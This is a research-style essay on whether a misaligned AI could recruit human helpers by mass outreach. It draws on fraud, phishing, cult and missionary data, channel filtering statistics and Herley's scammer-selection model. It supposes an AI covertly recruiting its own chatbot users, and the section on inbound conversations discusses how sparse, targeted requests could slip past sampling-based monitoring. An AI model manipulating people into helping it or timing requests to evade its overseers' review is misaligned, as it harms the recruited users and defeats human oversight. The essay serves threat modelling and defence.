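Lasting differences between people probably explain a good part of repeat compliance. In mail fraud, extra letters probably also increase it a lot, since scammers targeted people who had already paid. There is much less evidence that complying once makes a person more willing to comply again.

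### Susceptible to what?

Susceptibility is much less concentrated for some requests than for others. In *Phishing in Organizations*, almost a third of employees clicked on at least one of eight emails, and Lain and colleagues concluded that a large part of any workforce will eventually click if the emails keep coming. The employees most likely to click repeatedly were 18 and 19 years old, whereas the youngest victims of mail fraud were the least likely to pay again. Anyone can misread a phishing email on a busy day because it looks like ordinary work, but paying a psychic by post appeals to far fewer people.

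People who fall for one scam are more likely to fall for another, but most victims in the seized databases paid only one type. About 10% paid both a psychic scam and a prize scam. That is many times what chance would produce, though some of the overlap could come from scammers sharing lists. Whether a person complied with one request therefore only partly predicts whether they will comply with a different one.

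Loneliness may be one thing that different kinds of susceptibility have in common. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, surveyed 934 people from households that had recently paid mail scammers. Those who were lonelier or had little money for emergencies reported falling for fraud more often. The survey can't show which came first, and repeated fraud could also leave people isolated and short of money.

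Emotional use of chatbots is concentrated too. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers on over three million ChatGPT conversations to detect cues such as affectionate language or requests for support. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues, while most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways.

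The heaviest users also showed more signs of emotional dependence, both on the platform and in a 28-day experiment with 981 people. The experiment varied the version of ChatGPT and the instructions people received, but participants largely decided how much to use it. It therefore can't show whether heavy use made people dependent or people prone to dependence used it more.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead people to use AI more heavily, and raises the concern that the same people may be more easily affected by it. If so, the most susceptible users keep coming back to a chatbot by themselves, so no one has to compile a suckers list to reach them.

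Surveys give a rough idea of how many people this might involve. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) cites findings that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment to ChatGPT. That is close to the one person in 1,000 in the invented example, but nobody knows whether attached users would comply 10% of the time.

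### What concentration does to the recruitment argument

Concentrated susceptibility would limit how many people an AI could recruit, which supports the sceptic's case. Approaching each person a hundred times instead of ten would take 900 million more conversations. If everyone were equally susceptible, this would recruit nearly 90,000 more people, but with concentrated susceptibility it would recruit only about 3,500 more. An AI that has already talked to most of its potential recruits can't make up for a low compliance rate by asking more often.

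However, concentration makes a list of past compliers very useful. In the concentrated case, about 100 of the first 1,000 compliers comply again when approached a second time, which is 1,000 times the rate in the general population. An AI that managed to hold the initial ten million conversations would no longer need to talk to millions of people. The recruiter gains the most in the boost case, because past compliers are just as likely to comply again and new people keep joining the list.

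Depending on what the AI needs, a few people who comply repeatedly may be more or less useful than many who comply once. Filling a street takes many different people, so repeat compliance helps little. For months of errands, one person who keeps saying yes could be more useful than 50 people who each say yes once. The mail scammers' income depended on repeat compliance. Roughly 120,000 people paid them more than 20 times, and this group brought in 19 times as much money as the more than 500,000 people who paid once.

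But those repeat victims were mostly sending another $20 or $30. Presumably the payments stayed small because the letters kept asking for small fees, so the records don't show what would have happened if a scammer had asked for $5,000. The records therefore give little support to the idea that an AI could start with easy requests and lead people step by step to much harder ones.

A list of susceptible people also works best for the channel and request that produced it. Only 32% of the long-term victims who answered Langton and colleagues' survey used the internet regularly, so an AI that works online would have to find its own susceptible people.

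Concentration also helps defenders, since they can find the same people. Postal inspectors got their list from the return addresses on victims' envelopes. A chatbot company can see which users are most attached, and it could protect them without warning hundreds of millions of others.

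## How many who reply go on to do something useful?

Someone who agrees to help in a chat still has to do what they agreed to. In the invented building example, 20 of the 100 people who joined the group chat turned up, so the follow-through (f) was 20%. It can be far smaller if a task takes weeks and has many stages.

### Five steps that each keep 30%

Suppose an AI wants someone to rent an office for it. A person who has said yes must answer a follow-up message, choose an office, visit it, sign the lease and hand over the keys. If 30% of the people who reach each step complete it, then

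**f = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243**

or about 0.24%. Of 1,000 people who say yes, 300 are left after the first step, 90 after the second, 27 after the third, eight after the fourth and two or three after the fifth. None of the steps is especially hard, and 30% would be a good response to most requests from a stranger. Making each step easier helps less than one might expect if the task has many of them. Twenty steps that each keep 90% of people still lose 88% overall.

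Most of this loss disappears if one short act is enough. If 30% of the same 1,000 people completed that single step, there would be 300 helpers. Many scams have no follow-through stage because the scammer wants only a payment or a password, so a conversion rate from spam is a poor guide to how many people would do a long job.

Multiplying the rates works only if each one is measured among people who completed the previous step. Suppose 30% of people finish everything they start and the other 70% always give up at once. If each of the five steps were tested on a new group, every rate would be 30%. Their product would be 0.24%, although the true follow-through is 30%. Real behavior probably falls between this case and one where the steps are independent, so combining rates from separate studies will tend to underestimate f.

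People also drop out for reasons that have nothing to do with persuasion. Klandermans and Oegema studied a mass demonstration by the Dutch peace movement and give four reasons why someone might not take part: they don't sympathise with the movement, they never hear from its organisers, they aren't motivated to go, or they want to go but something prevents them. A more persuasive AI could motivate more people, but it couldn't remove obstacles such as having to work that day. Van Laer (2017) used data on 2,100 actual and potential participants in a Belgian climate march in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, and likewise found that personal networks and motivation matter at different stages.

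### Workshops and missionaries

Some of the best data on requests for a lasting commitment concern the Unification Church, whose members are often called Moonies. In the 1970s many people believed that the church brainwashed its recruits. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested this by following over 1,000 people who had agreed to attend one of its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left by their own choice within two years. Sexton (1984), in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

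This turnover kept the church small. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the chair of an anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, since most of those hundreds would have left.

An American study of 104 potential recruits, Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), found very similar results. After the first two days, 29% went on with a 21-day series of workshops, and 9% of the original group joined, so each stage kept about 30% of people. Those who joined believed in the church's teachings no more strongly than those who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside the church. This suggests the final step depended more on a person's friends and family than on how convinced they were, though only about nine people joined.

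Barker took the low rates as evidence against brainwashing. For a recruiter, 4% is remarkably high, because these people gave up their careers to sell flowers and hand out leaflets. But the 4% leaves out everyone who ignored a Moonie in the street, and the church worked hard to persuade those who came. According to Sexton, it flattered its guests, withheld important information from them and never left them alone. An AI could flatter someone by phone all weekend but couldn't surround them with friendly people in a house.

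Missionaries for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints often approach strangers, and *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) reports from church data that one in 1,000 of these cold calls leads to a conversion. *What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms?* (Poulsen, 2026) analyses the weekly records of 233 missionaries in southern Brazil from 2011, which show where the others drop out. For every 1,000 extra strangers the missionaries approached, about 35 more people heard a lesson and agreed to a return visit. Each pair of missionaries found about eight such people a week and baptised 0.22 people a week, or 2.7% of them. At that rate, the 35 would lead to roughly one baptism, the same as Stark's figure. The close match is partly luck, because the 35 is an estimate for additional contacts and not an average over all of them.

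However, Poulsen found no rise in baptisms after weeks in which missionaries had approached more strangers, even 11 weeks later. Missionaries may have approached more strangers when they had nobody promising to teach. Or they may already have had enough people to teach and been short of something else. An extra lesson was associated with more baptisms, and the increase was 1.8 times as large if a local church member was there. If missionaries were short of local members to join them, contacting more people would have achieved very little. An AI would have plenty of time for lessons, but it might also lack local people who could meet its recruits.

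According to a paper by Laurence Iannaccone and Rodney Stark, described in *Long-shot door-to-door evangelism* (2009), a dedicated Jehovah's Witness has about a 95% chance of converting nobody in a given year. That implies roughly one convert per 20 years of effort.

| Starting point | End point | Share who reached it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold call from a missionary | Conversion | 0.1% | Stark |
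| Agreed to a return visit from missionaries in Brazil | Baptism | 2.7% | Poulsen |
| Agreed to attend a Unification Church workshop in London | Full-time member two years later | 4% | Sexton |
| Attended a Unification Church workshop in the US | Joined | 9% | *Psychological induction into the large-group* |

When a request would take over someone's life, it seems reasonable to guess that a few per cent of people will follow through, provided they have already taken a real first step such as giving up a weekend. A simple deception might fool about 50 people per ten million, and if 4% of them followed through, that would be two people. Even 4% is probably too high for this group, because somebody who runs a program to see a postcard has shown no interest in joining anything.

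### Are the people who comply able to help?

A sceptic can also doubt that the remaining helpers would be any use. If 999,999 people in a million ignore a message, the one who answers may have unusually poor judgement, little money, few friends and no access to anything the AI needs. Some evidence fits this view, since most mail-fraud victims sent only small sums and many of the chatbot users who took drastic action were in crisis.

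The share of compliers who are useful depends on how often useful people comply compared with everyone else. Suppose 1% of people have the access an AI needs. If they comply at the average rate, 1% of compliers will be useful. If they comply at a tenth of that rate, only 0.1% will be, and the AI will need 1,000 compliers to expect one useful person.

Barker's Moonies don't fit the sceptic's picture. They were mostly middle-class, and one had a good history degree from Cambridge. According to Sexton, they were not measurably madder or less educated than other people, and Barker found nothing that clearly marked them out as suggestible. In *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) reviews psychological tests of converts to other new religions and also finds little to suggest that they are abnormally weak. But the Unification Church recruited one in ten of its workshop guests, and people who accept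 a one-in-a-million request may be much more unusual.

People who fall for scams can have a lot to offer the scammers. Shan Hanes was chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024) reports that he sent $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency wallet in 11 transfers between May and July 2023. According to NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency ‘pig butchering’ scam wrecks Kansas bank*, the money went to scammers who had duped Hanes in a "pig butchering" scheme, another name for romance baiting. Prosecutors said the scheme appealed to his greed. The bank was one of five in the US to fail that year. Its investors lost about $9 million, according to the Department of Justice, and the FBI recovered about $8 million of the stolen money. In August 2024 a court sentenced Hanes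 to more than 24 years in prison.

Hanes had access to far more money than most people, and he kept complying for weeks. He sent the scammers about as much as would 190,000 average victims in the seized mail-fraud databases. The case also suggests that people in important positions comply more often than one in a million. The United States has a few thousand banks, so one chief executive complying in one year is a rate of one in a few thousand. This figure is very rough, because the case made the news for being so extreme and nobody knows how many bank chiefs scammers approached.

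Research on investment fraud also suggests that victims are often well off, but comparing them with the general population can mislead. DeLiema, Shadel and Pak (2020) note earlier findings that victims have higher socioeconomic status than the general US population. DeLiema (2018) cites a study in which victims scored higher than non-victims on financial literacy. People need savings to lose in a fake investment, so investors who have never fallen for a scam are probably richer than average too.

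Comparing victims with other investors is more informative, as DeLiema, Shadel and Pak did in a survey of 214 victims and 813 investors. In a similar comparison, AARP found that victims were more likely to see building wealth as a measure of success in life. That fits what prosecutors said about Hanes, and many capable people share this trait.

For fraud in general, the results conflict:

- The Government of Canada's *Who is vulnerable to fraud* says that people with university degrees and incomes over $100,000 are just as likely to be victims as people with incomes under $30,000 who didn't finish high school.
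- Police Professional's *Who fraudsters really target* says that higher earners are more likely to report being victims, and suggests overconfidence as the reason educated people fall for several kinds of fraud.
- Wealth Professional's *Academic paper examines common victim characteristics* describes a study in which people with a higher net worth were less likely to say that anyone had defrauded them.
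- DeLiema also cites a 1997 survey that found consumers more vulnerable if they were older, less educated, single and poor.

Some of this disagreement may come from self-reporting, because better-educated victims may be quicker to realise what has happened. The studies also cover different frauds, and the pitch probably strongly affects who complies. A fake investment attracts people who have money and trust their own judgement with it, a different group from those attracted by a psychic's letter.

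The sceptic's claim therefore seems wrong as a general rule about people who fall for deception. It is more plausible when an AI openly asks for help with something illegal, because people with money and good jobs have more to lose by agreeing, and the AI can't rely on their greed unless it offers them something. None of the research on fraud victims tests a request like that.

### When only 1,000 people would do

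For some goals, each helper adds a little to a total of money, votes, petition signatures or online posts. That total is the number of useful compliers multiplied by their average contribution. Facebook's reminder to vote could bring out about 90,000 extra voters because it didn't matter who they were. It also doesn't matter much if most helpers are unreliable, as long as there are enough of them.

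Other goals need a person in a particular post, such as someone who can open a certain laboratory. Suppose only 1,000 people in the world hold such a post. That is one in eight million, so ten million randomly chosen strangers would include about one of them. Even if the AI could identify all 1,000 and start a conversation with each, the expected number of helpers would be only 1,000 × p × f, and talking to the rest of the world wouldn't raise it.

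| Share who comply and follow through (p × f) | Expected helpers if any of 10 million people will do | Chance of at least one helper among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

A rate of one in a million is enough for the first kind of goal but far too low for the second. For a 95% chance of at least one helper among the 1,000, about three in 1,000 would have to comply and follow through. As with the biolab assistants, the AI would then depend more on how persuasive it was than on how many people it contacted.

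The number of suitable people may be much larger than it first appears, because an AI could have several ways to reach the same goal. The scammers who fooled Hanes could have used anyone with access to a lot of money, not just the head of that bank. If 200 jobs would each serve the AI's purpose, and 1,000 people held each one, there would be 200,000 candidates. At a rate of one helper per 100,000 people, the AI could expect two.

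An AI might also reach the right person through someone they know. Stark reports that when missionaries meet a person by arrangement in the home of a Latter-day Saint friend or relative, 50% convert, 500 times the rate for cold calls. An ordinary person who complies and is married to a laboratory manager could therefore be more useful to an AI than thousands of strangers. But the 500-fold difference overstates the effect of an introduction, because friends and relatives have often interested the person in the church before the missionaries arrive. In Brazil, Poulsen found that names passed on by local members were not associated with more baptisms.

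People in important posts also use chatbots. If all 1,000 were typical weekly ChatGPT users, one or two would show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, based on OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. Even if each attached user had a 10% chance of carrying out what the chatbot asked, the expected number of helpers would be 0.15, and the chance of getting at least one would be about 14%.

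## How many people can mass outreach actually reach?

People can only agree to requests they receive, so the number who agree depends on reach (r), the share of attempts that lead to a conversation. In the invented building example, r was 10%. Real values depend heavily on the channel, because email providers, phone companies and social platforms look for different warning signs and some block far more than others.

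### Email

Email providers authenticate a message by checking whether it came from the domain in its address (the part after the @ sign). They also consider the sender's reputation, such as how often people marked earlier mail from the same domain as spam. Then they scan the text, links and attachments.

Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. If Gmail stopped exactly 99.9%, about 14 million spam emails a day would still get through. Gmail has 1.8 billion users, according to TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users*, so each would get one about every four months on average. The true blocking rate may be a little lower, since Google can't count spam that neither its filters nor its users recognise. TechRepublic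 also reports that Gmail now permanently rejects bulk email that breaks its rules for senders, so those messages don't reach the spam folder.

If an AI worded every email differently, scanning the text would be harder because there would be no repeated wording to recognise. Something similar already happens with attachments. Google says that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. But authentication and reputation checks don't depend on the wording, so a new domain that sends ten million emails in its first week would still look suspicious.

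The 99.9% figure applies to spam. A personal email from an ordinary account usually arrives, but someone who sends only a few isn't doing mass outreach.

### Phone calls

Phone companies also authenticate calls, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature with a grade from A to C. An A means the company knows the customer and the customer is allowed to use the number shown on the screen. According to the US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2026), the signatures help investigators trace calls and help phone companies' software assess them.

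Many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that about 42% of calls arrived with a signature, including 30% with an A. The largest American carriers signed 85% of the calls between them in 2025, but smaller carriers signed only 17.5%, according to TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services. The consumer group PIRG found that only 4,084 of 9,242 phone companies had fully installed the required software, News 12 reports.

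A signature also doesn't show whether the caller is honest. TNS (2026) concludes in a later report that authentication alone can't stop fraud, and that even calls with high grades can be unwanted or come from impersonators.

Americans received about 4.35 billion robocalls (automated calls) in July 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). Some were useful, such as appointment reminders, but 2.13 billion were telemarketing or suspected scams. The total for the previous 12 months was 48.7 billion, the lowest since September 2022. That is only modestly below the roughly 50 to 55 billion a year that Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports for the past five years.

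The rules seem to have contained the problem without shrinking it much. Scam and telemarketing calls averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* (2025). If those counts are comparable with the one for July 2026, unwanted calls rose by a fifth and then fell back to their 2024 level. They peaked in 2025 even though the FCC shut down 1,400 violators that year, a figure reported in *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025). The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) sets out plans for more trustworthy grades and stricter checks between phone companies. In July 2026 a coalition of 50 states was pressing the regulator for stronger rules, according to *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw,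 2026).

These figures count only calls that people received, so carriers may be blocking many more than before. But 100 million calls would still be less than a day's worth of American robocalls, so the number isn't much of an obstacle. More calls are probably lost when recipients block or ignore them. Phones and carriers offer tools for blocking unwanted callers, and the FCC has published guides to turning them on, according to WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026). Many people also ignore unknown numbers, and most of the test calls at Arizona State University went to voicemail.

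### Social and messaging platforms

Sending messages on a social platform requires an account, and platforms delete huge numbers of accounts. Meta (2026) took action against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It still estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. If Facebook has roughly two billion daily users, 5% is 100 million fake accounts in use on an average day.

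Of the 1.1 billion fake accounts Meta removed, it found 99.9% before anyone reported them, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*. The percentage covers only removed accounts, so it doesn't measure the share of all fake accounts that Meta detects. A platform could find every account it removes before users report it and still miss half the fakes.

The newest figure for scam accounts is from December 2026, when Meta (2026) announced that it had removed over 1.8 million accounts in three months for suspected sextortion (threatening to share sexual images of someone). In July it acted against 3.64 million dormant pages that could later have been used for scams, according to *3.6m ‘shell pages’ on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* (Sun, 2026). WhatsApp, which Meta owns, banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. A WhatsApp director said the company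 disabled them before the criminals could use them (Dawn, 2025).

Some defences target contact from strangers. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) describes a test of warnings about friend requests from suspicious accounts, such as those with few mutual friends. If a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, Messenger may warn the user and offer to have an AI review the messages.

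Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) argues that platform defences are still a bottleneck for operations that use AI. Meta's systems look for suspicious behaviour, such as a few devices running a very large number of accounts, which works however convincing the AI's writing is. Meta hasn't yet seen criminals make extensive use of AI agents that plan and act by themselves, and it doesn't expect defenders' advantage to last indefinitely.

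Meta has an interest in making its defences look good, but it also admits in the report that removals mostly displace threats rather than end them. For example, a Russian influence campaign called Doppelganger suddenly went quiet on Meta's platforms in 2026 but came back a month later, and the people behind it also started several smaller campaigns.

Stricter filters would also block more real users. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026. Roughly one in 12 was therefore a mistake. Platforms may also have financial reasons to be lenient. The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* reports that US lawmakers have called for an investigation into whether Meta profits from fraudulent advertising.

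### What a 30-cent account tells us

Many platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message, so every account needs a phone number. Sellers offer to receive these codes for buyers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked the daily price of this service for over 500 platforms and 197 countries. It typically costs less than 30 US cents per number, according to The Jerusalem Post.

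At 30 cents each, a million accounts would cost $300,000. That price is strong evidence that the text-message check alone won't stop a well-funded sender, but weaker evidence about platform defences as a whole. A low price could also mean that buyers won't pay more for accounts that soon disappear.

The cost of reaching people depends on how long the accounts last. If verifying an account costs 30 cents and each account starts ten conversations before the platform removes it, verification adds three cents per conversation, or $30,000 for a million. At the same price, if the platform removes 99 in 100 accounts before they send anything and the rest start ten conversations each, the verification codes alone cost $3 million for a million conversations.

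There is some evidence that bought accounts can survive. In late 2025, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence paid about €252 for fake engagement on seven platforms, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. More than 30,000 accounts supplied over 100,000 units of engagement. Four weeks later, most of the accounts were still active on most platforms, although the Russian network VKontakte had removed 96%. Accounts used for recruiting would probably not last as long, because messaging thousands of strangers bothers the recipients and is much easier for a platform to notice than artificially boosting a post.

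### From 100 million attempts to conversations

The table follows 100 million attempts through each channel. Only Gmail's 0.1% comes from a published figure. The other percentages are assumptions.

| Stage | Email | Phone calls | Messages from new social accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Get past the provider | 0.1%: 100,000 | 50%: 50 million | 10%: 10 million |
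| Person opens or answers | 20%: 20,000 | 20%: 10 million | 20%: 2 million |
| Person enters a conversation | 5%: 1,000 | 25%: 2.5 million | 5%: 100,000 |
| Reach (r) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,000 |

None of these channels comes close to the 10% in the building example. At that example's rates of compliance (1 in 10,000) and follow-through (20%), the expected number of useful helpers would be 0.02 by email, 50 by phone and 2 through social media. A million conversations would take 40 million phone calls, about seven hours' worth of American robocalls, or 100 billion emails, roughly the number Gmail blocks in a week.

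The email column is the most sensitive to its first assumption. If a provider treated the AI as a legitimate sender and delivered half its emails, the AI would have 500,000 conversations instead of 1,000. Few senders could keep that status while writing to 100 million strangers, because many would mark the message as spam.

Reach is also likely to fall as a campaign grows, because a provider that recognises the campaign can block the remaining messages. If that happens after a million deliveries, only a million messages get through, whether the sender attempts 100 million or ten billion. Multiplying N by r ignores this limit. But a sender who loses one set of accounts can start again with another, as the people behind Doppelganger seem to have done.

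### When people come to the AI

None of these filters protects a popular chatbot's users from the chatbot itself, so reach stays close to 100%. However, the company that runs the service can see the conversations and find patterns across a huge number of them. Meta, for example, uses classifiers to check what people type into its chatbot, Meta AI, and can also use them on the replies. It analysed about a month of prompts that one classifier had flagged as possible attempts at cybercrime, and found that nearly 92% involved developing ways to exploit software flaws. But Meta was looking for users who misuse the AI, and its report explicitly focuses on hostile use rather than unintended behaviour by AI systems. To catch a chatbot recruiting its own users, a company would have to look for suspicious requests in the chatbot's replies.

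Reading just a random sample of conversations would catch an AI that asked too many people. The next table assumes 100 million conversations a day (the volume in the Anthropic researchers' illustration), a compliance rate of 1 in 10,000, and a reader who always recognises the request. The third column comes from the rule of three, which this time helps the defender.

| Share of conversations with a request | Requests per day | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Expected compliers |
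|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 | One every 10 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 30 million | One every three years |

An AI that asks huge numbers of people for help is fairly easy to catch, and if it asks rarely enough to stay hidden, it gets hardly any helpers.

The trade-off is much milder if the AI can tell who is likely to agree. If the ten people it asks each day each have a 10% chance of complying, it gets one complier a day on average instead of one every three years. Software that reads every conversation could find requests this rare, but if it wrongly flagged even 0.01% of conversations, staff would have to sort through 10,000 false alarms a day. The company would also need some reason to trust the software, particularly if it were a copy of the same AI.

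Inbound conversations therefore strengthen the argument if a misaligned AI runs inside a popular service and carefully picks a few devoted users, but weaken it if the AI asks everybody and counts on a tiny rate of compliance. They also don't help an AI that has escaped its company's control, because it would leave most of its users behind and have to get past the same filters as any spammer. A human fraudster has the same problem, because using a chatbot to write messages doesn't give him access to the chatbot's other users.

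### Competition for attention

Even if every message were delivered, people have limited time for strangers. The average American already receives about 140 robocalls a year. If 100 rival systems each ran Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies, and every copy contacted one person a day, the average person worldwide would hear from three or four AI strangers a day.

Suppose people were willing to have one such conversation every four weeks. A single system could then talk to all eight billion people in that time, but each of 100 rivals would get only 80 million conversations on average. At a compliance rate of 1 in 10,000, each would still get 8,000 people to comply. Competition would lower that number further if it also made people warier, as employers seem to have become with tailored cover letters. Somebody who hears from four AI strangers a day may stop answering strangers.

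Having to divide people's attention matters less to the recruitment argument if the senders share a goal. A hundred competing scammers would each get a hundredth of the available attention. Copies of one AI working towards the same goal would lose nothing by dividing it, because it wouldn't matter which copy a person answered.

Attention is scarce in inbound conversations too, but people allocate it differently. Someone who chats with the same AI for hours every night has already chosen it over its rivals, so many messages from other AIs might not weaken its influence at all.

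## What does it cost to sort out those who will never comply?

In the invented building example, 100 people joined the group chat and the other 999,900 conversations failed. A human scammer could never sustain that many failures, so he has to guess early who is worth talking to. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley worked out what this guessing costs and when willing people are too rare to be worth looking for.

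### Herley's model

Suppose a scammer could talk to N people, and a share d of them are viable. He makes a net gain G from each viable person he approaches, while each false positive costs him C and yields nothing. An approach includes the first message and all the follow-up. In the recruitment argument, d corresponds roughly to p × f, the share of conversations that end in a useful act.

A scammer who approaches everyone gains G from each of the d × N viable people and loses C on each of the others. He makes a profit only if

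**d > C / (G + C)**

If 1% of people are viable, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. If one in a million is viable, it has to be more than 999,999 times. If the cost is zero, one viable person is enough, and Herley thinks bulk spam comes close to this.

The scammer can do better by being selective. Herley assumes that he gives each person a score based on what he can observe, such as their job or where they live, and approaches only those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more viable people but wastes effort on more of the others. If he approaches a share t of the viable people and a share w of the rest, his profit is

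**N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × w × C)**

He should keep lowering the threshold until the next group of people would cost more than it brings in.

In Herley's main example, a scammer scores potential victims, and a viable person scores higher than a non-viable one 90% of the time. One person in ten is viable, and the gain from a viable person is nine times the cost of approaching a non-viable one, so the scammer would break even by approaching everyone. At the most profitable threshold, he approaches 81.8% of viable people and 18.2% of the others. Among 1,000 people, 82 pay and 164 waste his time, for a profit of 572 times the cost of one approach. He leaves the other 18 viable people alone because finding them would cost more than they would pay.

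If only one person in 100 is viable and nothing else changes, the scammer has to be much choosier. He approaches only 34% of viable people and 1.3% of the others, and finds three or four victims per 1,000 people instead of 82, a 24-fold drop.

The drop gets steeper as viable people become rarer. With a gain of 100 times the cost, going from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold. There are ten times fewer viable people, and the stricter threshold reduces the number of victims by another factor of about 100. In a population of 200 million, the scammer would go from a handful of victims to almost certainly none, even though 200 people would still be viable.

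This seems to weaken an argument that often assumes rates of around one in a million, but the thousandfold figure depends on the scores following bell curves, under which almost nobody stands out as a near-certain victim. Some scammers have much better information. For example, those with a "suckers list" of people who have already paid hardly need to sort them.

Herley also points out that even a profitable strategy can bankrupt someone who has a long run of failures. If one approach in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 approaches all fail, leaving the scammer $20,000 down. He can't tell whether he has been unlucky or was wrong about how many viable people there are.

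### Why an absurd story can pay

Herley used the model to explain why so many emails offering a share of a secret fortune mention West Africa. On a website that collects such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% some other West African country. The story is so notorious that most people delete the email at once, and a scammer could easily claim to be from somewhere else.

Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to spend hours writing back to anyone who answers. A ridiculous story makes doubters drop out before he writes back to them. Herley thinks a more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would end up sending money, but would make less money overall because too many of the extra people would take up the scammer's time and then back out.

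Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails and rarely succeed, while a few scammers with better stories make more money. The article also suggests simpler reasons for mentioning Nigeria. Newcomers may copy relatives and friends who did well with the story. Victims also sometimes travel to check that the deal is real, and a Nigerian gang can more easily produce a fake minister in Nigeria than in Romania.

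This objection is fair, and Herley's account of the emails remains a clever guess. But the algebra still holds for anyone who has to spend effort on people who may yield nothing.

### How scam compounds sort people

Romance-baiting scams provide better evidence that scammers sort their targets, because people who worked in them have described how they did the sorting. Separately from their app experiment, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, focusing on scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived human trafficking. The other 30 had jobs such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer.

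The scam starts with messages to large numbers of strangers. When people reply, workers ask about their age, job, family, hobbies, daily schedule and experience with investing. One trafficking victim said the team used this information to decide whether to continue with a person. The workers befriend or court those who remain, and senior staff take over when it is time to ask for money.

Workers screen for people who have money and are receptive, which includes being lonely, replying quickly and showing little scepticism. They drop people who have little money, seldom answer, keep raising doubts or don't form an emotional bond. Most of this screening happens early, before the scammers have spent much time.

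Unlike the Nigerian emails, the opening message is often ordinary, such as a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. It puts off fewer doubters, so the scammers need more labour to sort out the people who will never comply. The labour is worthwhile to them because victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and relationship-building. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, technology and money laundering. This is a single division, and the 87% also worked on people who eventually paid, so the figure doesn't isolate the labour spent on false positives. But most of the division's labour went into conversation, which a language model can supply.

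All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used AI, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described an AI running the whole relationship-building stage. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, adds that gangs sometimes also collect ransoms for their workers.

### What changes when an AI does the talking

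Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied Herley's reasoning to language models in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argue that human-run scams get plenty of replies and are limited by the work of persuading those who reply. An AI that can talk to everyone who replies doesn't need a story that drives most people away. It can tell a believable one, and many more people would fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than for one claiming to be the son of a Nigerian king.

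The next table applies Herley's formula to an AI that scores people as accurately as the scammer in his example. For a recruiter, G is the value of one helper and C is the loss from one failed attempt.

| G divided by C | Viable people approached, if 1% are viable | Other people approached, if 1% are viable | Viable people approached, if one in a million is viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34% | 1.3% | Almost none |
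| 100 | 82% | 18% | 0.0015% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 64% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |
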